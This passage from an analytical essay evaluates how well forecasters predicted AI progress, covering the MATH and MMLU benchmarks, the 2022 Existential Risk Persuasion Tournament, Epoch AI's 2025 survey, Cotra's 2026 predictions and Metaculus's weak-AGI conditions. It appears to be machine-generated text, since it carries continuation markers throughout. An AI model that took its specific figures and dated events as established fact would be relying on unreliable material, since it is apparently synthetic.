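The MATH and MMLU results were far into the tails of the forecast distributions. Forecasters had expected a MATH score just above 50% in June 2025, but that score came three years earlier. Steinhardt had thought even their forecast was too optimistic. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. The limit can't explain the whole MATH miss, because a separate group that Steinhardt paid, whose forecasts had no such limit, put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026.

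Whether the MATH forecast was too low or too high also depended on a single day. Google published its score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. Google's model already existed by then, but the question was about published scores.

A year later, Steinhardt (2023) scored a second round of forecasts, including his own from July 2022, in *AI forecasting two years in*. The best MATH score was now 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and GPT-4's MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

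The rules of the MATH question mattered in this round too. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that score didn't count because the method used forbidden training data. The rules also banned calculators. Soon afterwards, in August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. A chart maker who allowed code would date an 80% score to that month, while one who followed the contest's rules would date it to a later model.

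A few people already knew some of the results that forecasters were uncertain about. One participant in the Hypermind contest wrote that they skipped the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

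| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because a better language model tends to do better on all four tests. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four for the same reason. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but this understates the chance of all four happening together. The table is strong evidence of one large error, and much weaker evidence that people generally underestimate AI.

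Some of the early forecasts were worse because they relied on old information. In the first stage, around July 2022, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Google had just published a score of 50.3%, but Steinhardt thinks the forecasters had not accounted for it.

Participants in the same tournament expected some other technologies to advance faster than they did. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. So the participants weren't cautious about all new technology.

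Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about slow changes or rare events. The same rule may not have predicted progress on the MATH benchmark, where the record jumped from about 7% to 50% in a day.

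### A better year for forecasters

By the end of 2024, forecasters had longer records to extend and had seen several surprises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people predicted the best results of 2025:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
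| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters weren't typical researchers, though. Most came through the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to flaws in the test than to the models. OpenAI's later audit found so many faulty problems that a model could reach 88% only by passing some of them. Before that audit, Epoch AI doubted that errors had held scores down, because between them, models had solved 87% of the problems. But some models had seen the solutions, so that figure doesn't show how many problems a model could solve on its own.

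Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the record from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra made the forecast.

### Forecasts from a trend line

Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale in hindsight by extending a straight line through the leading models up to September 2024 and comparing it with the models of the following year. The line was slightly too low. They chose September 2024 as the hardest case because it was just before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and all the models that later advanced the frontier were reasoning models. Judging by the two rates that Ho and colleagues fitted afterwards, a forecast that used only the rate from before April 2024 would have been about six months behind actual progress after a year.

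In January 2026, Cotra published a forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence of the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

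Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecast was much too conservative. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of December. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

The January median was too low, but only by about a sixth of a doubling. Going from 27 hours to 100 would take 1.9 doublings, or nearly seven months at METR's latest rate, and only six weeks of the year were left. Unless a model far above the trend appeared in those weeks, the March correction was further off than the forecast it replaced. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had added new tasks in the meantime. The old suite couldn't have measured a 24-hour horizon reliably.

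Cotra also predicted an ECI of 169 for the end of 2026, again by extending the trend. The highest score in January was 154, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166. At 15.5 points a year, the remaining three points would take about ten weeks, so the forecast was roughly on course. However, Epoch AI's refits of the index can change every score slightly.

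### Held up by an Atari game

Some milestone questions combine several tests. In 2020, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) began collecting forecasts of when a single AI system would meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test of about the standard of the Loebner silver prize, an old chatbot competition
- do well on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense
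- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The milestone is dated to when its last condition is met, and people disagreed about which condition that would be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest because it was the only one in which a person tried to make the system fail.

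In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd condition, GPT-4 with the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. Without the game, the milestone would date to early 2025, provided that GPT-4.5 could also meet the Winograd and SAT conditions. Counting the Turing test as met is also generous, because GPT-4.5 passed only with a persona prompt.

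The community's median date moved later while models were meeting the other conditions. The median was October 2025 when the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. By September 2025, it had moved to April 2027. One trader in that market bet against weak AGI arriving in time because of the game and the requirement for a single system. A reader who saw only the two medians might conclude that AI progress had slowed.

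Adding conditions delays a milestone even when none of them is especially hard to meet. Suppose each of four conditions has a 50% chance of being met by 2027. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is only 6%. If a single advance would meet all four, the chance stays at 50%. The Atari condition is probably among the more independent ones, since a company can improve a chatbot for years with no reason to test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play, but that game doesn't require quick reactions.

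### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts of language and mathematics scores made in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too late, some by years. Of those for 2025, some overestimated progress and others underestimated it. Forecasts that involve the physical world, such as those about laundry and carbon capture, have more often been too early.

Cotra's ten task predictions for 2026 show a similar split. Cotra gave five of them about an 80% chance of happening and the other five about 20%, which implies five successes by the end of December. By mid-August, AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, finished a Pokémon game and probably made a passable visual novel. The disputed mathematics paper would be a fourth success. AI still hadn't organised a wedding, and Cotra found no clear case of it organising a child's birthday party. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving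 30–50% faster than predicted. However, four successes is only one more than an even pace would have produced by then, with 60% of the forecast period gone. Cotra also points out that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

The same forecast can look too early at one point and too late at another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research. In late September 2025, models were a few points short of the scores forecast in the scenario for August. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's speed-up of AI research five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different quantities, and the speed-up estimate comes from METR and covers only one company, Anthropic. METR wouldn't be surprised if the company's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical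 rate.

Famous misses are a poor guide to how often forecasters go wrong. People still cite the 12.7% forecast for MATH, but they rarely cite the same contest's forecast for misleading images, which was too high. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters who gave a 90% range for each of 32 milestones should expect about three results to fall outside their ranges.

In 2026, a list of errors in long-range forecasts will contain too many early arrivals, even if forecasters are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If researchers expect a milestone in 2059 and AI reaches it in 2027, the error is clear in 2027, but if AI doesn't reach it until 2090, nobody can count the error before 2059. Steinhardt's contest avoids this problem because every forecast has a fixed date. For the 2016 survey, a fair test counts only milestones whose forecast date has passed. Of the five in the first table,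 that leaves translation and essays, which probably came early, and laundry, which came late.
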